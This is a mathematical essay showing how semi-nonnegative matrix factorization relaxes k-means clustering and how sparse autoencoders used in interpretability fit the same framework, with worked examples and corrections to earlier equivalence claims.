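# Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization as a relaxation of k-means clustering, and what it says about sparse autoencoders

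## What do k-means, semi-nonnegative factorization and sparse autoencoders have in common?

K-means clustering, semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (semi-NMF) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all describe a large set of data points using one shared set of learned vectors. K-means, the oldest of the three, dates from the 1950s. It sorts points into groups and represents each group by its average. Half a century later, *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced semi-NMF, which loosens k-means so that a point can be a mixture of several vectors instead of a member of one group. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers train them on a language model's activations, the vectors that the model computes at each token (a word or piece of a word), and then try to match each learned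 vector to a concept that a person would recognise.

An SAE also builds mixtures, but it uses only a few of its vectors at a time, which makes it more like k-means. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE as a generalisation of a "k-means autoencoder". This description doesn't establish that an SAE's learned vectors behave like cluster averages, a question that is easier to settle in a common notation.

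Let X be the data matrix, with p rows and one column for each of n data points. All three methods approximate it by a product:

X ≈ FGᵀ

The matrix F has p rows and K columns, and its columns f₁, …, f_K are the learned vectors. The matrix G has one row per data point. That row is the point's code, a list of K coefficients, so for point i the formula reads

xᵢ ≈ Gᵢ₁f₁ + Gᵢ₂f₂ + … + Gᵢ_K f_K.

Each method looks for an F and a G that make the squared error ‖X − FGᵀ‖² small, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The methods differ in which codes they allow. Interpretability researchers have made this comparison before. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recast the concept-finding methods of its day, including k-means and nonnegative factorization, as one problem. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) added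 SAEs as the same minimisation under a different constraint.

### K-means

K-means divides the points into K clusters and represents each cluster by its centroid, the average of the points in it. The aim is to make the total squared distance between points and their centroids as small as possible. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody has a fast method that always succeeds, so most people use Lloyd's algorithm, which Stuart Lloyd of Bell Labs devised in 1957 for turning signals into digital codes. It starts from K guessed centroids and alternates two steps:

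1. Assign every point to the nearest centroid.
2. Replace every centroid by the average of the points that now belong to it.

Neither step can raise the error. The first assigns each point to its nearest centroid. The second replaces each centroid with its group's average, which is optimal for a fixed assignment because the vector f that minimises Σ‖xᵢ − f‖² over a group must satisfy Σ(xᵢ − f) = 0, and only the average does.

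Suppose we run k-means on the points 1, 2, 6 and 9, with starting centroids at 1 and 2. The first assignment puts 1 in one cluster and 2, 6 and 9 in the other, for a squared error of 65. Averaging moves the second centroid to about 5.67, which reduces the error to 24.7. The point 2 is now nearer to the first centroid, and reassigning it reduces the error to 12.2. Averaging again moves the centroids to 1.5 and 7.5 and reduces the error to 5, after which nothing changes. On larger data sets, the final clustering depends on the starting centroids and may not be the best one.

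In matrix form, the columns of F are the centroids, and row i of G is one-hot, with a 1 in the position of point i's cluster and 0 elsewhere. Column i of FGᵀ is then the centroid of that cluster, so ‖X − FGᵀ‖² is the k-means error, as Ding and colleagues observe.

### Semi-nonnegative factorization

Ordinary nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) requires X, F and G to have no negative entries. This suits data such as pixel brightness or word counts, and it means that NMF builds each data point only by adding parts. But a product of nonnegative matrices is itself nonnegative, so the closest NMF can get to an entry of −5 is 0. Negative entries are common. Subtracting the mean from a data set creates them in every coordinate that varies, and neural network activations often have both signs even before centring. One could preprocess the data to make them nonnegative, but Barez, Wu and colleagues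 (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this may distort the structure one hopes to find.

Semi-NMF keeps the nonnegativity constraint on G and drops it for X and F. A column of F is a point or direction in the data space, so its coordinates can be negative. An entry of G is the amount of f_k present in xᵢ. Zero means that f_k is absent, so a negative amount would make no sense. Ding and colleagues arrive at the same rule from clustering, since k-means centroids usually have mixed signs while the cluster assignments are zeros and ones, which are never negative. The next section explains how relaxing k-means replaces those zeros and ones with arbitrary nonnegative amounts.

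The algorithm for semi-nonnegative factorization resembles Lloyd's algorithm for k-means. It alternates between solving a least-squares problem for the best F with G fixed and improving G with F fixed. The second step multiplies each entry of G by a nonnegative factor, so no entry can change sign. Multiplication would leave any zero entry at zero, so the algorithm starts G from the k-means codes with 0.2 added to every entry.

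Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to the neuron activations inside the multilayer-perceptron (MLP) blocks of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, with K between 100 and 400. They gave the two reasons above for using it: nonnegative amounts tend to produce additive, readable parts, and the neurons take both signs. They then labelled each learned vector by looking up the tokens with the largest coefficients in G. They imposed sparsity on F, by keeping only the largest entries in each column, but not on the codes, which could mix any number of vectors.

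### Sparse autoencoders

In an SAE the sparsity falls on the codes. It is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input x, and in the baseline form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use, it computes

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The first formula is the encoder, which takes K weighted sums of the input and applies an activation function σ that sets most of them to zero. The second is the decoder, which multiplies the result, z, by the matrix W_dec and adds the decoder bias b, a learned vector that is the same for every input. The hidden units are called latents. When latent k is active, it adds z_k times the k-th column of W_dec to the reconstruction. W_dec therefore corresponds to F in the factorization, and the latent activations z for point i correspond to the i-th row of G. Subtracting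 b from every column of X leaves approximately FGᵀ.

Three activation functions recur in the literature. Write v for the weighted sums that enter σ.

- ReLU replaces each negative vₖ by 0 and leaves the rest alone. This does not give many zeros by itself, so training adds a penalty on the total size of z.
- JumpReLU keeps vₖ if it exceeds a threshold τₖ, which the SAE learns for each latent, and otherwise returns 0.
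- TopK keeps the s largest entries of v and sets the others to 0, with no need for a penalty.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls TopK the most popular choice at present. One argument for TopK is that the penalty in ReLU training has the side effect of pushing all activations towards zero, including those of latents that should be strongly active, as Gao and colleagues note.

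The sign of z matters more for the comparison with semi-NMF. ReLU outputs are nonnegative by construction, and so are those of JumpReLU as long as no threshold is below zero. TopK could keep a negative entry if fewer than s of the sums were positive, so Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU on top. They report that this makes no visible difference to training because the largest sums are almost always positive anyway. The codes of a standard SAE therefore satisfy the constraint of semi-NMF. Its reconstructions, after subtracting the bias, lie in the set of all sparse nonnegative combinations of the decoder columns, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes as a cone. Nelson and colleagues adopt a variant that falls outside semi-NMF because it keeps the s entries of largest absolute value with their signs. They chose it because nonnegative codes often lead an SAE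 to use two nearly opposite decoder columns for a single axis.

Two differences remain even for the standard SAE. The first is how the codes are computed. K-means and semi-NMF search for the best code for each point, while an SAE computes it in a single pass through a fixed encoder. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this amortised inference, because the encoder is trained once and each later code takes little compute. SAEs do this for speed, since a separate search for every token does not scale to modern language models. But it adds a constraint on G, which may contain only codes that the encoder can produce. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) writes the SAE as a sparse-coding problem with exactly this constraint, and notes that the encoder may miss the exact solution.

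The other difference is that an SAE usually has many more latents than the data have dimensions. The motive is the superposition hypothesis. As stated in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each its own direction, and that an activation vector is a sum of nonnegative amounts of a few of them. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, and one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Shafran and colleagues, by contrast, used far fewer vectors than the layers have neurons. With as many columns as an SAE has, nonnegativity alone would constrain nothing. Already at K = 2p, F can consist of a positive and a negative unit vector along each axis, and nonnegative codes then reproduce any data set perfectly while revealing nothing about it. The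 constraint therefore has to come from the limit on the number of active latents.

In practice, SAEs fit well despite their fixed encoder. Fel and colleagues compared them with semi-NMF on the activations of four vision models and found that SAEs had lower reconstruction error at the same level of sparsity. This is partly because the comparison was made at equal sparsity, and semi-NMF does not aim for sparse codes.

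### One point, coded three ways

Suppose that p = 2 and K = 3, with f₁ = (2, 0), f₂ = (0, −2) and f₃ = (−2, 2). These vectors add up to zero, so they could be the centroids of three equally large clusters in centred data. Each method would normally learn its own F, but here all three use the same F so that only their codes can differ. Let the SAE have no biases and the encoder matrix W_enc = ¼Fᵀ, and let the data point be x = (3, −1).

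K-means assigns x to the first cluster, because the squared distances from x to the three vectors are 2, 10 and 34. Semi-NMF can combine vectors, and 1.5f₁ + 0.5f₂ equals x exactly. The SAE's encoder produces the sums 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and the outcome depends on the activation function.

| Method | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Semi-NMF | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | (3, −1) | 0 |
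| SAE with ReLU | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | (3, −1) | 0 |
| SAE with TopK, one active latent | (1.5, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 |

K-means and the TopK SAE pick the same vector, f₁, but their errors differ. The SAE's code, (1.5, 0, 0), is one-sparse, which means it has at most one nonzero entry. That entry can be any size, so the SAE can scale f₁ to fit the point, while k-means can't because its code is one-hot. Semi-NMF has other perfect codes here. The three columns sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every coefficient doesn't change the reconstruction. The code (2.5, 1.5, 1) therefore fits as well as the one in the table, and only a preference for sparse codes distinguishes them.

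The ReLU encoder found the exact answer because f₁ and f₂ happen to be perpendicular. For the point (−1, −1), the exact code is (0, 1, 0.5), but the encoder returns (0, 0.5, 0), with a squared error of 1. Fel and colleagues remark that one optimisation step of NMF is similar to a linear map followed by a ReLU. In this example the two are identical, since taking one gradient step of size ⅛ on the squared error from an all-zero code, then setting the negative entries to zero, gives ReLU(¼Fᵀx). Semi-NMF would go on taking steps. Training would find better encoder weights than ¼Fᵀ, but it could not remove the error at every point. In the sparsest exact code, the coefficient of f₁ is x₁/2 for points between f₁ and f₂, and (x₁ + x₂)/2 for points between f₁ and f₃, and no single weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ equals both.

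### Two meanings of k

The letter k has different meanings in this literature. In k-means it is the number of clusters, and Ding and colleagues use it for the number of columns of F. In TopK SAEs it is the number of latents active on one input. Gao and colleagues use it this way and write n for the total number of latents. Nelson and colleagues write K for the total and k for the number active, while Fel and colleagues do the reverse. From here on, K is always the number of clusters, columns of F or latents, and s is the number of latents active on one data point, which the SAE literature also calls L0. A k-means code has s = 1 whatever K is. A TopK SAE with "k = 32", a typical setting, has s = 32 and possibly millions of latents, and one with "k = 1" has one active latent per input, rather than one cluster in total.

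In k-means, Lloyd's second step makes the columns of F averages, and it relies on every point belonging wholly to one cluster. Semi-NMF and SAEs drop this condition in different ways, but their learned vectors occupy the same place in the formula. Which constraints on G make the columns of F cluster averages?

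## How does relaxing the cluster labels turn k-means into semi-nonnegative factorization?

Semi-NMF comes from writing the k-means error in two ways and loosening one of them. Let gᵢₖ be the entry of G in row i and column k. For the one-hot codes of k-means,

Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ‖xᵢ − fₖ‖² = ‖X − FGᵀ‖².

The left side, the weighted-distance error, adds up the squared distances from the points to their own centroids. The right side is the factorization's reconstruction error. Ding and colleagues state the equality without proof in the semi-NMF paper. Bauckhage (2015) complained in *k-Means Clustering Is Matrix Factorization* that most authors treat it as self-explanatory, and worked it out term by term.

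### Why the two errors agree for one-hot codes

Expanding the squared distances in the weighted-distance error gives three sums:

Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ‖xᵢ‖² − 2 Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ xᵢ·fₖ + Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ‖fₖ‖².

For the reconstruction error, column i of X − FGᵀ is xᵢ − Σₖ gᵢₖfₖ. Squaring its length and adding over all points gives

Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖² − 2 Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ xᵢ·fₖ + Σᵢ Σₖ Σₗ gᵢₖgᵢₗ fₖ·fₗ.

The middle sums are identical for any G. The first sums are equal because each one-hot row adds up to 1. The last sums are equal because each one-hot row has a single nonzero entry, which is 1. So gᵢₖgᵢₗ is zero whenever k and l differ, gᵢₖ² equals gᵢₖ, and the triple sum reduces to Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ‖fₖ‖².

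So the equality requires each row of G to sum to one and have a single nonzero entry. Ding and colleagues drop both requirements. They write k-means as a matrix approximation, then let the entries of G take any value between 0 and 1, or any positive value, and remark that the approximation will generally be tighter. Allowing any nonnegative value gives semi-NMF.

### What fractional codes do to the two errors

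Once the codes are fractions, the weighted-distance error and the reconstruction error differ. For example, if the vectors are f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 2 on the number line and the point x = 1 has code (½, ½), the weighted-distance error is ½·1 + ½·1 = 1. The reconstruction is ½·0 + ½·2 = 1, which equals x, so the reconstruction error is 0.

For any code that sums to one, the gap has a simple form. Writing x̂ᵢ for the mixture Σₖ gᵢₖfₖ,

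Σₖ gᵢₖ‖xᵢ − fₖ‖² = ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + Σₖ gᵢₖ‖fₖ − x̂ᵢ‖².

The last term is the spread of the vectors around their mixture. It is zero only if all the vectors with positive weight are equal, so the two errors differ whenever the mixture combines distinct vectors.

It therefore matters which form of the error one relaxes. With weights that sum to one, the weighted-distance error of a point is an average of its squared distances to the K vectors. An average cannot be lower than its smallest member, so putting all the weight on the nearest vector is always optimal. With vectors at 0 and 2, the point x = 0.5 has squared distances 0.25 and 2.25, and its best code is (1, 0). At x = 1 the two distances tie, so every split gives an error of 1, including the hard assignments. Allowing fractional weights therefore doesn't reduce the best error below that of k-means. Dropping the condition that weights sum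 to one is worse, because setting all of G to zero then gives an error of zero.

The reconstruction error behaves differently because it depends on the distance from x to a weighted sum of the vectors. With vectors 0 and 2, the code (0.75, 0.25) reproduces x = 0.5 exactly. One-hot codes reach only 0 and 2, nonnegative codes that sum to one reach every point from 0 to 2, and unrestricted nonnegative codes reach every nonnegative number. All of semi-NMF's advantage in fit over k-means comes from the reconstruction-error side of the equality.

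Some papers still extend the equality to fractional codes. *A Unified Matrix Factorization Framework for Classical and Robust Clustering* (Majumdar, 2025) does so for fuzzy c-means, which gives each point a degree of membership in every cluster and weights the squared distances by the memberships raised to a power m > 1. The paper equates this weighted error with the reconstruction error of a factorization whose codes are the same powers. The two errors differ in the example above. With m = 2, the weights are ¼ and ¼, so the weighted-distance error is ½, while the reconstruction is ½ and its squared error is ¼.

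Ding, He and colleagues (2008) were more careful in *On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means*. For codes that sum to one, they split the reconstruction error into the squared terms gᵢₖ²‖xᵢ − fₖ‖² and the cross terms gᵢₖgᵢₗ(xᵢ − fₖ)·(xᵢ − fₗ). They argued that the cross terms should roughly cancel, which would leave the fuzzy c-means error with m = 2. But in the example the squared terms add up to ½ and the cross terms to −½. Whenever a mixture fits a point well, the total error is near zero, so the cross terms must offset the squared terms. The approximation is therefore worst for the points that gain most from mixing. Ding, He and colleagues also proved that the weighted-distance error bounds the cross terms, but that error need not be small.

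### Are the codes probabilities?

A fractional code gᵢₖ can also be read as the posterior probability of cluster k, the chance that point i came from that cluster given where it lies. *Nonnegative Lagrangian Relaxation of K-Means and Spectral Clustering* (Ding, He and Simon, 2005) presents such probabilities as a benefit of keeping the codes nonnegative, and the semi-NMF paper uses the same interpretation to motivate one of its variants.

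Semi-NMF codes are not in general probabilities, because the entries for each point need not sum to one. In the semi-NMF paper's illustration, with seven points in five dimensions and K = 2, the row sums of G range from 0.65 to 2.00, and two entries exceed 1. Multiplying a column of G by a positive number and dividing the matching column of F by it leaves the product unchanged, but such rescaling cannot make every row sum to one. The last point's code, (0.84, 1.16), is larger in both entries than the fifth point's, (0.14, 0.60), so its sum remains larger however the columns are scaled.

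The 2008 paper on equivalence acknowledges that the codes can be read strictly as posteriors only under this condition. *Similarity-based Clustering by Left-Stochastic Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Gupta and colleagues, 2013) imposes it, calls the result soft k-means, and interprets the entries as probabilities of cluster membership. Even with this condition, the entries aren't membership probabilities. If a point belonged to cluster k with probability gᵢₖ, its expected squared distance from its centroid would be the weighted-distance error, but soft k-means in this form minimises the reconstruction error. A posterior would also depend on how tight the clusters are, and the codes don't. Suppose that the two vectors at 0 and 2 are the centres of equally common normal distributions with standard deviation 0.5. The point 0.5 then came from the first with a probability of about 98%, yet its code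 is (0.75, 0.25).

It is safer to read the entries of G as amounts. *A Review of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Methods for Clustering* (Türkmen, 2015) comes close to this reading when it describes a dense code as expressing a point through a weighting of several centroids, which it calls undesirable if the goal is to cluster. Taking the largest entry in each row still turns the amounts into labels, and in the seven-point illustration this recovers the k-means clusters. But the labels depend on the lengths of the columns of F. Dividing f₂ by 6 and multiplying the second column of G by 6 leaves the fit unchanged but moves all seven points into the second cluster.

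### Which constraint to drop

The relaxation behind semi-NMF took about a decade to reach its final form. It began with a rescaling of the k-means codes. If cluster k has nₖ points, dividing column k of G by √nₖ and multiplying fₖ by √nₖ leaves FGᵀ unchanged. The rescaled code matrix, H, has nonnegative entries, and its columns are orthonormal: they have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so HᵀH = I. With the best F for these codes, the k-means error becomes

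tr(XᵀX) − tr(HᵀXᵀXH),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is fixed by the data, so k-means amounts to making the second as large as possible.

In 2001, Zha, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Relaxation for K-means Clustering*, kept only the condition HᵀH = I, which turns a hard search over partitions into a problem solved exactly by the K leading eigenvectors of XᵀX. These eigenvectors usually have entries of both signs and do not label clusters, so Zha and colleagues needed a further matrix decomposition to assign points to clusters. (Arora and colleagues describe this relaxation as also keeping H nonnegative, but it allows any orthonormal matrix.) In 2005, Ding, He and Simon proposed keeping the nonnegativity instead, so that the codes themselves would indicate the clusters. Semi-NMF, whose journal version Ding and colleagues published in January 2010, also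 keeps the codes nonnegative and drops orthogonality. It factors X directly as X ≈ FGᵀ, with no constraint on F.

Each step that removes a constraint enlarges the set of allowed codes, so the best possible error can only fall or stay the same. For equal K this gives

SVD ≤ semi-NMF ≤ semi-NMF with orthogonal G ≤ k-means.

Reading from the right, the rescaling above turns every k-means solution into a factorization with nonnegative and orthonormal codes. These are a special case of nonnegative codes, which are in turn a special case of codes with any signs. When the codes can have any signs, the singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the best F and G, and its error is the sum of the squares of all but the K largest singular values of X.

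The three points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with K = 2 are an example of how much the errors can differ. If nonnegative columns must be orthogonal, no row can have two nonzero entries, so each point uses only one vector, which can be scaled to any length.

| Codes allowed | Problem | Best squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | K-means | 0.50 |
| Nonnegative, orthogonal columns | Orthogonal semi-NMF | 0.38 |
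| Nonnegative, each row sums to one | Soft k-means of Arora and colleagues | 0.33 |
| Nonnegative | Semi-NMF | 0 |
| Any sign | SVD | 0 |

Soft k-means does not appear in the chain because neither it nor orthogonal semi-NMF contains the other. Both lie between k-means and semi-NMF. The SVD and semi-NMF have the same error in this case, but not always. For the points 1 and −1 on a line with K = 1, the SVD fits both exactly, while semi-NMF can fit only one of them and has an error of 1.

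On real data, the errors of the SVD, semi-NMF and k-means can be close together. Zha and colleagues took 50 documents from each of five newsgroups, scaled every document to length one, and computed the SVD error as a lower bound on the error of any clustering. The bound was 219.0, and the best clustering they found had an error of 223.9, so the error of the best semi-NMF with K = 5 must lie between the two. The gap is small relative to these errors, but larger relative to what the methods capture. The total squared length of the documents is 250, of which the clustering accounts for about 26 and the SVD for 31. For the seven-point illustration, Ding and colleagues report residuals of 0.27940 for the SVD and 0.27944 for semi-NMF, so the nonnegativity constraint barely increased the error in that case.

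### From k-means labels to mixed codes

The order of errors concerns the best solution of each problem, which an algorithm may fail to find. The semi-NMF algorithm has some protection against this because it starts from the k-means codes, with 0.2 added to every entry. Its least-squares update of F is

F = XG(GᵀG)⁻¹.

For one-hot codes, GᵀG is a diagonal matrix of cluster sizes, and the formula returns the cluster averages. The multiplicative update of G is

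gᵢₖ ← gᵢₖ √( [(XᵀF)⁺ + G(FᵀF)⁻]ᵢₖ / [(XᵀF)⁻ + G(FᵀF)⁺]ᵢₖ ).

A⁺ keeps the positive entries of a matrix A and sets the rest to zero, while A⁻ does the same for the negative entries and removes their minus signs. The numerator exceeds the denominator exactly when a slightly larger gᵢₖ would reduce the error, so gᵢₖ grows in that case and shrinks when the denominator is larger. Ding and colleagues prove that neither update can raise the error. They report that the procedure typically takes about 100 iterations. It may still stop at a local optimum.

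For the points 1, 2, 6 and 9, k-means found the centroids 1.5 and 7.5, with an error of 5. Semi-NMF starts from the one-hot cluster labels with 0.2 added to every entry, so the codes are (1.2, 0.2) for the first two points and (0.2, 1.2) for the others. Updating F then gives vectors at about 0.21 and 6.21. These are no longer the centroids, but the reconstructions are still 1.5 and 7.5 and the error is still 5. The reconstructions and error stay the same for any data because one-hot rows sum to one. Adding 0.2 to every entry is therefore the same as multiplying G by an invertible matrix, and the new F undoes the multiplication. So semi-NMF starts at exactly the k-means error, and its updates never increase it.

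In this example, the first update of G multiplies each point's code by √(xᵢ/x̂ᵢ), which moves the reconstructions to about 1.22, 1.73, 6.71 and 8.22 and cuts the error from 5 to 1.24. Further updates bring the error towards zero. This perfect fit doesn't depend on the two clusters, because a single vector f = 1 with codes 1, 2, 6 and 9 also achieves it. Neither the F update nor the G update pulls the codes back towards their starting labels. Ding and colleagues' theorem linking the factorization to k-means requires the columns of G to be orthogonal, which their algorithm does not enforce.

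## Does requiring orthogonal codes give k-means back exactly?

Requiring orthogonal codes does not give k-means back exactly. Nonnegative codes with orthonormal columns place each point in at most one cluster, as k-means does, but they don't fix the size of its coefficient. In the three-point example above, this freedom lowered the best error from 0.50 to 0.38. The common claim that the two problems are identical goes back to several papers by Chris Ding and his co-authors, and it becomes true if the constraints include one more equation.

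### Why orthogonal columns leave one entry per row

The equation GᵀG = I requires, among other things, that different columns of G are perpendicular, so for k ≠ l

Σᵢ gᵢₖgᵢₗ = 0.

Because G has no negative entries, no term in this sum is negative, so the sum can be zero only if every term is zero. Then for each point i, at least one of gᵢₖ and gᵢₗ is zero. This holds for every pair of columns, so row i has at most one nonzero entry.

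The proof uses the signs of G's entries and assumes nothing about X. It fails if G can have negative entries, because the terms can then cancel. For example, the columns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are orthonormal but contain no zeros. The proof also allows a row of all zeros. The point for that row belongs to no cluster, and its reconstruction is the origin.

Nonnegative orthonormal codes are therefore one-sparse. Ding and colleagues call such a G a "bona fide cluster indicator", and it records which cluster each point is in. But k-means codes must also satisfy a condition on the size of their entries.

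### Theorem 10 and its proof

In Theorem 10 of the semi-NMF paper, Ding and colleagues state that semi-NMF and four related factorizations are relaxations of k-means when G is orthogonal. They begin the proof by eliminating F. With GᵀG = I, the reconstruction error is

‖X − FGᵀ‖² = tr(XᵀX) − 2 tr(FᵀXG) + tr(FᵀF).

Setting the derivative with respect to F to zero gives F = XG, and substituting this back leaves

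tr(XᵀX) − tr(GᵀXᵀXG).

The rescaled k-means codes of the last section led to the same expression, and the task is again to maximise tr(GᵀXᵀXG). At this point Ding and colleagues write that the maximisation is known to be "identical to (kernel-)K-means clustering", and cite two earlier papers, one of them the spectral relaxation by Zha and colleagues. (Kernel k-means replaces the inner products in XᵀX with another measure of similarity.)

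The word "identical" claims more than the theorem does. As the last section showed, every k-means clustering gives a nonnegative orthonormal G with the same error, which is all that "relaxation" requires. For the problems to be identical, every nonnegative orthonormal G would also have to come from a k-means clustering, and most do not. (The last formula in the proof even omits the condition G ≥ 0. Taken literally, it describes the SVD.)

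In the rescaled k-means codes, all nₖ points of cluster k have the same entry, 1/√nₖ. Orthonormality requires only that the squares of a cluster's entries add up to one. For a cluster of two points, the k-means entries are (0.71, 0.71), but (0.6, 0.8) also has length one, and it gives the second point a larger multiple of fₖ than the first. Pompili, Gillis and colleagues (2012) noted in *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering* that equal entries imply orthonormality, but not the reverse.

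### The missing condition

The equation that closes the gap is

GGᵀ1 = 1,

where 1 is the vector of n ones. To see why, let cₖ = Σᵢ gᵢₖ be the sum of column k. Entry i of GGᵀ1 is then Σₖ gᵢₖcₖ, and the condition requires it to equal one. So no row of G can be all zeros. Each row has exactly one nonzero entry, and if that entry is in column k, the sum reduces to gᵢₖcₖ = 1. Hence gᵢₖ = 1/cₖ for every point in cluster k, and the entries within a cluster are equal. The column has length one, so nₖ/cₖ² = 1 and each entry is 1/√nₖ, exactly as in k-means. Conversely, the k-means codes satisfy the condition, because their column sums are √nₖ and (1/√nₖ)·√nₖ = 1.

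Since F = XG, the reconstruction is XGGᵀ, so each reconstructed point is a weighted sum of data points, with weights from one row of GGᵀ. The condition makes those weights add up to one, so the sum is a weighted average.

Narayana Prasad and Hanasusanto (2018) published this equation as a correction in *Improved Conic Reformulations for K-means Clustering* and proved the equivalence. They call it a binarity requirement because it forces the vector that assigns points to a cluster to contain only zeros and ones. They attribute the incorrect claim to a 2005 conference paper by Ding, He and Simon and a 2006 paper by Li and Ding. A footnote adds that, as far as they understand, those papers proved only one of the two implications. They do not discuss Theorem 10, but the last step of its proof has the same gap. They used the condition for optimisation. It is quadratic in G, so they could rewrite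 k-means as a convex problem, which is still NP-hard but has relaxations that computers can solve efficiently.

*On the Equivalence of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means*, the longer version of the 2005 conference paper, also contains a theorem that orthogonal NMF is identical to k-means. Here the proof works, because Ding, He and colleagues also assume that each row of the code matrix sums to one, so a row with a single nonzero entry must be one-hot. "Orthogonal" can only mean that the columns are perpendicular, since if they also had length one, every cluster would contain a single point. They introduce the row sums as a normalisation that simplifies the analysis, after scaling each data point so that its entries add up to one. But the assumption still restricts the codes after this scaling. For example, the best multiple of (1, 0) for approximating (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5, while the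 assumption would require 1.

### What orthogonal codes do instead

Without the extra condition, orthogonal codes solve a different clustering problem, which Pompili and colleagues identified for nonnegative data. To derive it, scale each column of F to length one, call the result uₖ, and let the codes absorb the lengths. The columns of G stay perpendicular, so each point still uses only one direction. If a point x uses direction u with coefficient t, its squared error is

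‖x − tu‖² = ‖x‖² − 2t(x·u) + t².

The best coefficient is t = x·u, provided that this is not negative. The remaining error is

‖x‖² − (x·u)² = ‖x‖² sin²θ,

where θ is the angle between x and u. Fernsel and Maaß (2021), in *Regularized Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and K-means Clustering*, obtain the same sine formula, and they show that restricting the coefficient to 0 or 1 brings back the ordinary distance ‖x − f‖. K-means measures how far a point is from a centroid. Orthogonal codes measure how far it is from a line through the origin.

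Adding up the errors, the best clusters and directions are those that maximise

Σₖ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢₖ,

where the inner sum runs over the points in cluster k. This resembles spherical k-means, a variant of k-means that scales all points and centroids to length one and maximises the sum of the cosines. Pompili and colleagues therefore describe orthogonal NMF as a weighted variant of spherical k-means. It squares the cosines and weights each one by the squared length of the point. A simpler name is clustering by direction, since each point joins one direction from a fixed origin and has its own length along it. Multiplying a point by any positive number leaves it in the same cluster as long as the directions stay fixed, whereas in k-means it may move to another.

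Let Xₖ be the matrix whose columns are the points in cluster k. The best direction for the cluster is the unit vector u that maximises ‖Xₖᵀu‖², which is the leading left singular vector of Xₖ. The maximum is σ₁², the square of the largest singular value, so the cluster's error is ‖Xₖ‖² − σ₁². This gives an algorithm that, like Lloyd's, alternates between assigning points to clusters and updating the clusters. It assigns each point to the direction with the largest x·u, then replaces each direction with the leading left singular vector of its cluster.

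The squared lengths can change the direction a lot. Suppose a cluster has one point at (10, 0) and nine at (1, 1). Spherical k-means weights all ten equally and gives a direction 41° from the horizontal axis. The ordinary mean lies at 25° because the long point has more weight. The leading singular vector lies at 5°, so the long point nearly determines the direction by itself.

Pompili and colleagues argue that this weighting is an advantage when the noise has the same size for every point, because the noise is then smaller relative to the length of long points. They tested this on synthetic data with 450 points in six clusters, where each point was a random multiple of its cluster's direction plus noise of fixed size. Orthogonal NMF recovered the clusters more accurately than both k-means and spherical k-means, as expected on data that fit its assumptions. They also compared the methods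 on twelve collections of text documents with known topics. Spherical k-means was more accurate than k-means on ten of the twelve, in one case by 68.7% to 43.6%. Their two-step algorithm for orthogonal NMF was also more accurate than k-means on ten, and less accurate on the other two by only 0.1 percentage points. Compared with spherical k-means, it was more accurate on five, less accurate on five and tied on two. So direction was clearly more useful than distance for these documents, but weighting by squared length had no consistent benefit.

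### Four points that the two methods group differently

There are seven ways to divide the points (1, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 10) into K = 2 clusters, and only five are different up to symmetry.

| Clusters | K-means error | Error of clustering by direction |
|---|---|---|
| One per axis | 81 | 0 |
| (10, 0) alone, the others together | 61.3 | 1 |
| The two short points, the two long points | 101 | 101 |
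| (1, 0) with (0, 10), (10, 0) with (0, 1) | 101 | 2 |
| (1, 0) alone, the others together | 127.3 | 100 |

Clustering by direction groups the points by axis and fits them perfectly. The two points on the horizontal axis share the direction (1, 0) and have coefficients 1 and 10. With the same grouping, k-means would represent both by their mean, (5.5, 0), which is 4.5 away from each. The total squared error over all four points would be 4 × 4.5² = 81. K-means has a lower error when one of the two points farthest from the origin gets its own cluster. The remaining three points have their mean at (⅓, 3⅔) and a total squared error of 61.3, most of it from the other far point.

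The perfect solution violates the k-means constraint GGᵀ1 = 1. In its orthonormal form, the first column of G is (1, 10, 0, 0)/√101, whose entries sum to 11/√101. The entries of GGᵀ1 for the points (1, 0) and (10, 0) are therefore 11/101 ≈ 0.11 and 110/101 ≈ 1.09, but k-means requires both to be 1.

### Data with negative entries

Pompili and colleagues assume that X is nonnegative, but most of their argument also applies to semi-NMF, which is meant for data of either sign. In semi-NMF, F is unconstrained, so the formula F = XG holds for any data. Ordinary NMF requires F to be nonnegative, and XG is guaranteed to be nonnegative only if X is. Narayana Prasad and Hanasusanto therefore assume nonnegative data at this step, but they point out that their corrected equivalence with k-means does not need this assumption.

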